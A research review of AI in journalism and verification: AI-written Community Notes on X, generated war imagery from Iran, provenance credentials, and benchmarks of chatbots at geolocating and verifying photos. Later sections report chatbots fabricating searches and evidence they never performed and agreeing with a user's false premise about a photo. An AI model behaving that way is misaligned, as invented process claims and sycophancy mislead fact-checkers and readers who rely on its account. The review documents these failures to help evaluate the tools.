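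All four newsrooms began the year with rules that required clear labels on AI-assisted content. By the autumn, Dagbladet had stopped labelling individual articles because so many of them involved AI, and VG had replaced its labelling rule with a vaguer promise to inform readers. None of the quizzes carried a label. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) indicates that American newspapers seldom tell readers about their use of AI either. Fact-checkers who promise readers a repeatable method have more reason to disclose their use of AI if it is now involved throughout the process.

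Reisjå and Løvlie describe a "catch-22" in which newsrooms rely on expert staff to catch AI's errors, but using AI for routine work may leave fewer people with the chance to become experts. Their study was too short to show a loss of skill, so this remains a prediction. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 sources, argues that editorial judgement moves to language models through everyday work without anyone deciding that it should. If so, a fact-checker could sincerely say "we keep the decision" while mostly approving what the software suggests.

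### AI-written Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, has gone much further than fact-checking organisations in letting AI write. Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers propose short, sourced notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI programs that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-written for the volunteers, who rate them under the same system as human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026. X's chatbot, Grok, drafts these notes and revises them in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

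Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 people about X's community notes programme and the plan to add AI to it. Many liked the idea of community notes but thought X had implemented it badly. Notes often appeared too late, and on divisive subjects they often never appeared because the two sides could not agree. Interviewees also pointed out that nobody knows who writes or rates the notes, whereas IFCN signatories must publish their methods and funding.

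The interviewees saw speed and volume as the advantages of AI-written notes. They said AI could draft concise notes, combine several volunteers' suggestions and find existing fact-checks faster than a person. They also said it makes things up, sounds confident when it is wrong and misses local context, and most wanted a person to supervise anything it wrote. X's volunteers do review the notes, so the disagreement is partly about whether raters without professional training are good enough.

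From these interviews, Bozkurt and colleagues developed a model that divides the work into tiers. Users flag a post, and AI sorts and assigns it. Volunteers, with AI's help, write quick notes on simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, a misattributed quotation or a claim that professionals have already checked. Professionals investigate claims that are complex, disputed or potentially harmful. Volunteers can pass claims that prove too difficult to the professionals.

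The model is sensible, but it relies on AI to decide which claims matter, which NRK's system failed to do. It is also hard to judge in advance how difficult a claim will be to check. A fact-checker might have to watch hours of council meetings to check the mayor's remark about the levee, even though it looks like a simple question of who said what. If AI sends such a claim to the volunteers and none of them escalates it, the professionals will never see it. The researchers call for tests of hybrid systems like this.

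Several studies now show how AI-written notes do in practice. Their results appear to conflict.

| Study | Notes compared | Period | AI notes that X displayed | Human notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All AI notes and all human notes | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% | Less than half the AI rate |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and the people who wrote on the same posts | November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

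*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, or 7.4% of all notes in the period. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes by the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The human success rate is about twice as high in Li and Bakker's data as in R Street's, most likely because the two studies covered different posts. At the time, X offered AI writers only posts that enough users had flagged as misleading, while people could write about any post, including obscure ones whose notes few volunteers would ever rate. Much of AI's lead in the R Street figures may therefore come from working on posts where notes were more likely to succeed.

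Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem, because on posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. A slightly larger share of them would also have been displayed, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes on average, although the advantage was smaller on the right. The advantage was minimal on posts about AI-generated content, where fact-checkers might most want help.

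Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. They work for X's Community Notes team, but an outside count found a similar share. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of notes in the first three weeks of May.

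To keep AI from overwhelming the volunteers, X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. The limit depends on a score, which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 scores 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. A score of 20% raises the limit to 500. X's AI writer also filters its drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly. As a result, it produced 52% of the displayed notes while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. NRK had no comparable way to decide which of its 10,000 possible fact-checks were worth a person's time.

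All these figures measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was true. For human-written notes, helpfulness and accuracy seem to go together. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. That may not hold for AI-written notes, because raters reward neutral, well-sourced prose, which AI can write even when it is wrong. Before a new AI writer can publish, at least 95% of its links must work, but the test doesn't check whether the linked pages support the notes.

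The Columbia Journalism Review found many AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One, about an event in September 2025, stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Another called the serving president a private citizen. Volunteers kept both from being displayed, but almost anyone would notice these errors. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung, who built an early AI note writer, describes a more worrying problem. The program tended to write that something had not happened after seeing only a small amount of research. Raters are less likely to catch that mistake, because they would have to search for the event themselves.

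It is also unclear how much AI adds to volunteers' work and how much of that work it replaces. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues call AI's contribution additive and take the 42% to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative, but some people may have stopped looking because AI usually submits a note first. X's AI writer submitted the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with others.

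A rough calculation suggests that AI writers have both added to the total number of notes and replaced some human ones. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. If X's own AI writer still supplied 52% of them at the end of that year, everyone else was supplying about 89 notes for every 100 displayed before the change. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so human output would have fallen by at least a tenth.

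AI writers may not have caused that fall. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that volunteers were already leaving sooner. Of those who joined in the first half of 2023, 63% were still writing six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who joined in late 2024. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* reports that requests, notes and ratings also fell in the three months after Grok's launch. People may have been asking the chatbot instead. The tiered model needs volunteers to rate AI's notes and pass on difficult claims, so a continued decline in participation would weaken it even if AI kept the number of notes high.

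### Whether AI could replace professionals

Bozkurt's interviewees said that community notes and AI could support professional fact-checking but not replace it. They have an obvious interest in this being true. Meta has dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States in favour of community notes, and Google, which gave Full Fact more than £1 million for its AI work in the previous year, has withdrawn that funding. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) reports that the keynote speaker at the profession's annual conference in June 2026 told fact-checkers, "We do not need to reinvent ourselves". X's staff have the opposite interest, and Li and Bakker have previously published with them.

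Some of the claim is already out of date. Short notes on misleading posts are a form of fact-checking, and AI now writes about half of the notes that X displays. The only humans who review them are volunteers. The interviewees would probably reply that these are the easy cases, and they may be right. None of the studies compares AI with professionals on difficult claims, so we can't tell from the data on notes.

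The claim also rests partly on principle. If a fact-check by definition needs a person to take responsibility for it, AI can't replace fact-checkers, however accurate it becomes. That is a reasonable rule for a profession that has to correct its mistakes in public. But one editor could take responsibility for a lot of AI-written work, so the rule alone would not protect many jobs.

The interviewees' best practical argument is that new claims require new evidence. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees, who develops AI for fact-checking, observed that researchers usually test AI on old claims that many articles on the web have already refuted. When a claim is new, somebody has to find the statistics, obtain the recording or telephone the clerk. Volunteers and AI writers then draw on the result. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that community notes often rely on professional fact-checks when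 a claim is hard to verify. If fact-checking organisations closed, the notes could get worse even if the software stayed the same.

This makes professionals hard to do without for now, but that may change. An AI agent could also email the clerk, and the Bozkurt interviews and the Norwegian trials both date from 2025, when models were weaker than they are now. A fair test would give AI and professional fact-checkers the same new claims before anyone has published an answer, then have independent experts judge the verdicts and whether a reader could repeat the work.

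## Open-source investigation when footage can be generated

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli missiles struck the Tajrish district of Tehran on 15 June 2025. Iranian state television later broadcast a surveillance video from Borhan Street that seemed to show the strike. WITNESS says the video appeared on 15 June, but according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025), it aired on 3 July. In the video, one explosion tears into the upper floors of a building, and another in the road throws cars and motorcycles into the air.

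BBC Persian (2025) compared the video with pictures from just after the attack and from the repair work some days later, and confirmed it as authentic. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no conclusive signs of fakery. But Alimardani and Gregory (2025) report in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that some detection tools found evidence of generative AI, and that forensic experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. Those experts belong to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network that WITNESS runs. WITNESS calls the case unsolved, but its own experts took one side in the dispute.

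The video was a recording of a screen playing CCTV footage, and it had no metadata from the original file. Filming a screen can blur a picture and distort movement, which may explain some of the oddities. The buildings and damage that the BBC matched show that the video fits the scene, but somebody could have altered the vehicles in real footage without affecting those matches.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Other evidence shows that the strike killed civilians, so nobody needs the video to establish that. The video matters far more for claims about the time between the two explosions or the amount of traffic on the road. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether the event happened and whether the footage is a true record of it.

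### The Evin Prison video

A fake can show a real event at the right place and on the right day. Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) quotes Human Rights Watch, which used satellite images, heat data, informed sources and early online reports to establish that the strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18. Forensic Architecture (2025), a research group that reconstructs attacks from visual evidence, examined satellite images and found signs of six strikes, including one on the south gate and nearby offices.

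At 12:05, an account on X posted a six-second black-and-white video of the prison gate blowing up. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or mentioned it before withdrawing it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) matched the gate to a 2023 photograph with the same missing tiles and bare shrubs. But the strike came in June, and genuine pictures of the damage show trees in leaf. DW concluded that someone had probably used AI to animate the old photograph.

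An investigator who geolocated this video would have found the right gate, because the source photograph showed it, and could also have confirmed that bombs hit the gate that day. But the fake video gave a false idea of how the attack was carried out. It shows a clean, precise blast, whereas Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) reports that the attack came during visiting hours and killed scores of civilians, including prisoners and their relatives.

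### Matching a place and time

In their Reuters Institute article, WITNESS staff argue that generative AI has weakened three assumptions behind open-source investigation. One is that footage is more likely to be genuine if it matches a real place and time. This used to be sound because few forgers had the skill or patience to make a fake match a real skyline and its shadows.

Geolocation can remain useful for rejecting footage even after AI has made it much less useful for confirming it. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators can match 95% of genuine videos to the stated place, but only 5% of fakes. A match then multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by 19, and a failed match multiplies the odds that it is fake by 19. If AI lets 60% of fakes match, a match multiplies the odds that a video is genuine by only about 1.6, but a failed match still multiplies the odds that it is fake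 by 8.

When WITNESS wrote in late 2025, video models still struggled to recreate real places in consistent detail. But a forger who starts with a real picture doesn't need to recreate the place. In March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted "before and after" satellite images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first image to a February 2025 Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was an AI-generated version of the first with damage added, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that it carried the invisible watermark Google puts on its AI images. Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show damage there.

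Geolocation showed that the caption named the wrong country. If the newspaper had named Bahrain, investigators could have confirmed both the place and the attack, and only a comparison with genuine images of the damage, or a close look at the picture, would have revealed the fake. Symeon Papadopoulos, a researcher in media verification, told DW that most people know so little about satellite images that they would probably miss a small change.

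Chatbots can make matching even less reliable. WITNESS gave Gemini its altered picture of the burned shopping centre in Kut and asked when it was taken. Gemini answered that the shadows and street activity fitted the false October timestamp. It mentioned the July fire only when WITNESS asked whether the picture showed the building as it looks now. In another test, ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings as the location of a generated "CCTV" video labelled as the Gaza border, although the scene did not exist.

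### Repeating the steps

Open-source investigation also assumes that other people can repeat the work, so readers don't have to trust the investigator. But fact-checkers have found that a chatbot's answers vary, and WITNESS showed that they can also depend on what the questioner seems to believe. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when WITNESS asked about it neutrally. When WITNESS said it had read that the photograph came from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details.

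People who already believe the false caption are the most likely to ask such a leading question. Publishing the exact question would let readers notice the problem, but they might get a different answer if they asked it themselves. In October 2025, several models did not flag a doubtful date on a picture from Gaza, but they gave better answers when the same test was repeated later.

Repeatability can also fail when public material disappears. Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, began delaying its images of the Gulf on 6 March 2026. In April, after a request from the US government, it began withholding them indefinitely, including those taken since early March. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) quotes the investigator Benjamin Strick, who said the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after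 a strike, when accounts still conflict. The trade publication SatNews (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored the images. Investigators can now check many older claims, but months after those claims spread.

Reporters found partial substitutes during the blackout. The Washington Post used satellite images Iran had released showing damage to US bases. Its reporters compared them with earlier Planet images and with free, lower-resolution images from the European Copernicus satellites, and found no sign of tampering. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures across 15 US military sites, including ten that Iran's images did not cover but that reporters found in older Planet images. Material from one side in a war can be good evidence if investigators can check it against an independent source.

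### Open data and bias

WITNESS also questions the traditional argument that open data guards against an investigator's bias because everyone can inspect the same evidence. It took a news photograph of a flood rescue in Spain, added an Arabic street sign and changed some of the rescuers' clothing to military uniforms. Gemini confidently placed the altered image in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT named no country at first, but it offered to search for similar scenes only in Arabic-speaking countries.

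The original picture was openly available from several news outlets, but that would have helped only an investigator who ran a reverse image search instead of accepting the chatbot's guess. WITNESS chose all these examples to illustrate failures with 2025 models, so they don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. Measuring that would require systematic geolocation tests.

A more lasting problem is that open data is uneven. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) points out that Iranian state media documented the civilians killed by foreign strikes in 2026, but nothing similar existed for the thousands of protesters killed by Iranian security forces that January. Iran's government then cut internet connectivity to about 1% of its usual level from 28 February. An investigator could work impartially through everything online and still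 see far more evidence of the deaths from foreign strikes than of the protesters' deaths.

### Genuine pictures dismissed as AI

On 1 March 2026, the photographer Erfan Kouchari took pictures of people after a strike in Niloofar Square, Tehran, for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist said the pictures were very likely AI-generated. As proof, the user posted "heatmaps" and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. Forensic heatmaps usually highlight suspicious areas of an image. Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani that these heatmaps did not look like normal forensic output, and one thought they were AI-generated themselves.

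Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side, showing the same three people in identical positions. He had processed the published versions heavily, which may have made them look artificial. He wrote that even the raw files would not persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position, which is strong evidence that the scene was real. But both men supplied the same photo agency, so someone who distrusted the agency could dismiss both men's photos.

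A week later, an account calling itself a research institute challenged a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that compress differently from the rest. Craig Silverman of Indicator showed that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture, so the result was not evidence about the original file. Silverman could find the error because the account had published its analysis. The thread still received more than 600,000 views.

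False accusations are even harder to correct when genuine and generated pictures of the same event circulate together. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), a strike on a school in Minab killed about 170 people on 28 February, and news organisations have since reported that a US military investigation found the United States responsible. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how Iran's foreign minister posted a genuine photograph of rows of small graves, which some opposition accounts called AI-generated. Full Fact found that a different picture linked to the deaths was AI-generated. Someone who hears that "the picture from Minab" is fake may not know which one the fact-checkers examined.

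WITNESS reports that about a third of the cases its Rapid Response Force analysed were authentic media falsely labelled as AI. People send the force only material they already doubt, so the figure doesn't apply to all disputed footage. But it does show that experts asked to find fakes spend much of their time defending genuine recordings.

### How investigators are adapting

WITNESS wants investigators to record every step and cite each piece of footage so that others can repeat the work. This takes time when newsrooms are rushing to publish, and a full public log could expose the person who filmed. Investigators may have to keep part of the record private and ask readers to trust them on that part.

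Investigators looking for the earliest copy of a video now also have to investigate who posted it. Fittarelli and colleagues traced the Evin video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts. Almost all had been silent until January 2025, and they posted at the same hours with identical strings of hashtags. The researchers concluded that an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran the network. They think the video's appearance during the bombing suggests advance planning. But the strikes had begun 48 minutes earlier, which might have been enough time to animate an old photograph. The timing alone is therefore weaker evidence than the accounts' behaviour. The work needed special access to data from X, and the report came out almost four months after the attack.

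When a forger alters real footage, an earlier original may exist. *OSINT Pulse January 2026* (Puzhakkal, 2026) summarises a warning by the trainer Henk van Ess that detection tools often miss hybrid fakes, in which AI changes only part of a real scene. Searching for the original can expose fakes that the tools miss. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, traced an altered picture of Iranian protesters to a frame from a genuine video that a BBC Persian reporter had shared on 31 December 2025. Forgers can make such searches harder by using black and white and low resolution, as the maker of the Evin video did.

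Knowing who supplied a picture is not enough to verify it either. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs after suspecting that AI had altered some of them. According to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), agencies had received the suspect pictures from the French firm Abaca Press, which got them from the Iranian agency SalamPix. Der Spiegel could find its pictures at three German agencies, but they all had the same origin. Abaca also distributed Kouchari's genuine photographs, so its name on a picture could not show whether the picture was genuine. DW receives about 140,000 agency images a day, far too many to trace each one to the photographer.

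Corroboration is harder to judge when the people behind a fake also supply the witness accounts. Soon after the Evin video appeared, other accounts in the same network posted that they had heard the explosions. Treating those posts as corroboration would have made the fake look more credible. During an internet shutdown there may be no second recording, and an investigator who insists on one will reject some genuine footage.

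People who know a place can sometimes resolve a doubt quickly. When Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for food in Gaza, appeared online with a blanket covered in garbled English, some users took the text as proof that AI had created him. Alimardani and Rigot explain that such misspellings are common on cheap textiles sold in places where English is mainly decorative. After the Minab strike, people doubted that children would have been at school on a Saturday, but EBU's *AI on the frontlines* notes that Saturday is a school day in Iran. Local experts can't always point to a public source for what they know, and those who live near the fighting may be in danger if an article names them.

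### Provenance credentials

Provenance is the documented origin and later handling of a file. A content credential stores part of that history with the picture, such as which device or program created it and what edits followed. The main shared standard for these credentials is C2PA. A digital signature lets a program detect later tampering. Google's SynthID instead hides a watermark in output from Google's own AI models. Finding that watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI produced at least part of a picture, but its absence means little because a forger could have used another company's model.

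A camera credential could have helped Kouchari by recording the capture and each edit. But few cameras and news organisations use credentials, and platforms often strip them from uploaded files. Labels that depend on platforms are unreliable too. In April 2026, Indicator found that YouTube had failed to label half of the test videos made with Google's own generator. For now, an investigator can't infer from a missing credential or label whether footage is real or generated.

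A valid credential also does not show whether the caption is honest. In May 2025, a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Gaza run by a group backed by Israel and the United States. Farid found no signs of AI, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that the video misled viewers by suggesting that Palestinians welcomed the operation. A credential would have confirmed the recording without settling whether it was misleading. Similarly, if someone had used a credentialed phone to film the Borhan Street footage playing on a monitor, the credential would show only that the phone had filmed a monitor.

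Credentials can endanger the people they are meant to help. Guards at Iranian checkpoints searched phones in January 2026 and detained people who had protest footage. Alimardani and Gregory therefore want credentials to describe how someone made a file without identifying the person. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses encrypt recordings and choose what identifying data to attach. Removing the name protects the witness but gives investigators less information for judging whether to trust the source.

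### Expert help lines

Journalists who can't tell whether a suspected fake is real can ask the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has put them in touch with forensic specialists since 2023. WITNESS also set up a version for Brazil's October 2026 election. These services give small newsrooms access to tools and skills they could not afford, but there are far fewer specialists than suspicious videos.

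The specialists may not reach an answer. WITNESS's *TRIED Benchmark* describes a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures, and the force's experts could not determine whether it was authentic. The Borhan Street case shows that experts can also disagree. A newsroom should ask what the specialists examined and whether they had the original file, since a detector can give a confident but misleading score on a poor copy. The accuracy of automatic detectors is a separate problem that needs systematic testing.

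It also helps to check each clip in a compilation separately, because it may mix real and generated footage. Full Fact examined a compilation of supposed strike footage, and two experts suspected AI in some clips but thought another was probably real.

### What counts as enough evidence

Formal standards seem to have changed less than practice. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is the main international guide to investigating war crimes and human rights violations with online material. Its advance version already had a deepfake satellite image on the cover. No later edition appears to have replaced the protocol.

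Courts still usually rely on human investigators to explain how they collected and checked a video. WITNESS staff expect AI assistance to make that explanation harder, because an investigator can't fully explain how a chatbot reached its answer. They also worry that courts will raise an already high standard for images and videos. A higher standard would keep out more fakes like the Evin video, but also more genuine recordings whose makers can't supply an original file or a second angle.

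Emily Tripp, director of the conflict monitor Airwars, told the Columbia Journalism Review that investigators increasingly need expensive satellite images before people with power will believe that civilians were harmed. A single high-resolution image from Airbus costs in the low hundreds of dollars, which a large newspaper can afford but which adds up for a small group investigating many strikes.

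Satellite images can't replace every witness. In January 2026, people in Iran sent WITNESS several photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. The photographs show only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. With no skyline or street sign to match, an investigator would have to rely heavily on the word of whoever took them, and might be unable to publish that person's name.

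## Tests of chatbots and detection tools as verifiers

Geolocation is one of the easiest verification skills to test because the photographer knows where the picture was taken. A tester removes the location data from the file, gives the picture to a chatbot and measures how far off the answer is. The open-source investigative group Bellingcat has run such tests since 2023, and its rankings have gone out of date within months.

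### Finding where a photograph was taken

Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* describes a 2023 test of Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard chatbots. Dennis Kovtun gave them photographs from two Canadian cities, told them the city and the date, and asked for coordinates. Bing placed Edmonton's City Hall at a bridge that wasn't in the picture. For a street in Ottawa, it reported camera settings from a file that contained none and linked to a photo album that didn't exist. Its coordinates were only a few hundred metres off, but the street was near the city centre, so simply guessing the centre would also have been close.

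In June 2025 Bellingcat tested how well 20 models could geolocate 25 of its staff's own holiday photographs, a total of 500 runs, and compared the results with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, and the rest did worse.

Two months later, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated the trial without five photographs that Bellingcat had since published. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or trail). Google's AI Mode came first. It was the only model to recognise a beach hotel and Ferris wheel as Noordwijk in the Netherlands, while GPT-5's more advanced modes placed them in France. GPT-5 did much worse overall than o4-mini-high, the winner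 in June, which OpenAI had just removed from its menu.

Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, report on Bellingcat's much harder test from October 2026. They gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online and accepted only one set of coordinates per photograph. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of where they were taken, and several models placed at least 10 within one kilometre. The results can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the photographs and the scoring both changed, but Postma and Ramalho judge that the models have improved markedly.

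A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers about 2,000 square kilometres, compared with about 3 for a radius of one kilometre. Even the larger circle saves an investigator a lot of searching if the answer is right. But the investigator doesn't know in advance which answers are right, and must find the exact spot to verify a geolocation.

The scoring method also affects which model seems best. GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Google Street View images, awards up to 5,000 points per guess and barely distinguishes between nearby answers. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50.

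In a smaller test from November 2026, fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) asked six tools to locate ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？*, 2026). The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 kilometres. Six of its ten answers were within one kilometre, but three were more than 25 kilometres off, which the median does not reflect. Two other tools, GeoSeer and Doubao, were less precise on most photographs but more consistent, and they earned more GeoGuessr points. An investigator who checks every answer would probably prefer ChatGPT. The Paper ran each photograph only once and warns that chance may have affected the results.

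Its fact-checkers had also rated the photographs for difficulty beforehand. The one they rated easiest showed a Los Angeles street with a bus stop sign and a landmark building, yet Gemini 3 placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photograph that people had rated as moderately difficult. A checker who reviews only the answers for photographs that look hard will therefore miss some errors on those that look easy.

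### Comparisons with human experts

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic described its own evaluations and said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photographs. Bellingcat ran its October test to examine that claim. The chart in Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* covers 6,000 photographs, but its lines for human performance come from a 2024 study of GeoGuessr players, so the people and the models worked on different pictures. Game players also work differently from investigators, who can spend days on one image and search any map they like.

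*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models more fairly by giving them the same 500 Street View scenes. Three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, named the right country 90.0% to 97.3% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 91.2% of the time, more often than one of the experts. The players sometimes used clues that the models did not receive, such as a compass, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The champion, Radu Casapu, told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models.

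The models were much worse at explaining their answers. Talreja and colleagues had the experts write down the visible evidence for each location. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human graders, to score how well other explanations matched the experts'. The experts' explanations averaged 57 out of 100 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 44. A model given the location but not the picture scored 18, and several small open models did only slightly better.

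The models invented some of their evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but its answer also cited a Google Maps search that had confirmed the exact village, although the model had no access to any tools. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he thinks models recognise a place from many cues at once and then look for evidence to support the answer.

This makes a model's explanation unsafe to publish even when its location is right. Some explanations do cite evidence that a reader can look up. When ChatGPT located a seaside photograph from Chile for The Paper, it cited a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, promenade and boathouse in the bay. The Paper warns, however, that a model that starts with the wrong place can keep finding documents that seem to fit it.

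*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they were more accurate in North America and Western Europe than in places with less data. Investigators who work on wars outside those two regions can expect worse results than the global average.

All these trials score the tool's answer on its own, but professionals rarely use it that way. Postma told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that he uses chatbots to interpret details he might not catch immediately. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since the cook still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025). None of the trials timed skilled investigators with and without a chatbot. A tool that is wrong half the time can still save hours if each bad lead takes five minutes to reject, but it can waste more time than it saves if each takes an afternoon.

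### Checking news photographs

Fact-checkers also need to know when a picture was taken and who took it. In mid-2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, on ten photographs by professional photojournalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that 14 of 280 answers (5%) gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did so just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot received 40 queries, about 11 of the 14 correct answers came from GPT-5 and about three from the other six chatbots combined.

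This is a strict standard, since an answer with the right street and date still failed if it named the wrong photographer. But a fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly through a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for the description. One of them mistook a kitchen in Morocco, damaged by the 2023 earthquake, for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both scenes. Grok misidentified a flooded street in Valencia as Venice, Italy, after giving too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

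Every chatbot also called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza on the grounds that a thorough reverse search had not found it in reputable outlets. A failed search, like a librarian's failed catalogue search, is evidence against an item only if the search would probably have found the real one. A search based on a description is unlikely to find one particular photograph, so its failure is almost no evidence that the photograph is fake.

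Copilot reported image searches and checks of metadata and copyright records that never happened, and concluded that a picture of the earthquake in Myanmar showed a cathedral in Moscow. An academic quoted in AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* says Grok can reproduce the style of a fact-check without carrying one out properly.

The Tow Center tested chatbots only on real photographs, so it couldn't measure how often they accept fakes as real. The news agency AFP has documented such cases. In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) traced a picture that appeared to show a fugitive Philippine politician in Portugal to a web developer, who had made it with Google's image generator. Google's AI Mode had told users that the picture was authentic. Gemini and Copilot also accepted as real a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir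 that Google's AI had generated. Checking for Google's hidden watermark would have been a better test than asking a chatbot.

AFP (2025) also found the opposite error, in which Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, misidentified a genuine photograph of a girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen. Fact-checkers usually notice such cases because something went wrong, so these examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also date from 2025.

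Full Fact's newer test is more systematic. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, shortly before publishing their article. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, several models identified an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described a Polish religious procession as a protest in Southampton. Full Fact does not give the number of questions, so the share of wrong answers is unknown. Claims that fact-checkers consider worth an article are also likely to be harder than average.

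Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation, also made several of the errors. OpenAI's objection is harder to answer, because Full Fact's prompts did contain links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may never have seen the picture. A model that hadn't seen it should have declined to judge it, but in such cases the test measures unjustified confidence more than skill at reading images.

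Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its fact-checks. Many answers improved, often because the chatbot now cited Full Fact's article. For example, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave a corrected answer. A test done a week after a fact-check appears may therefore measure whether the chatbot can find it.

### Sources and the language of the question

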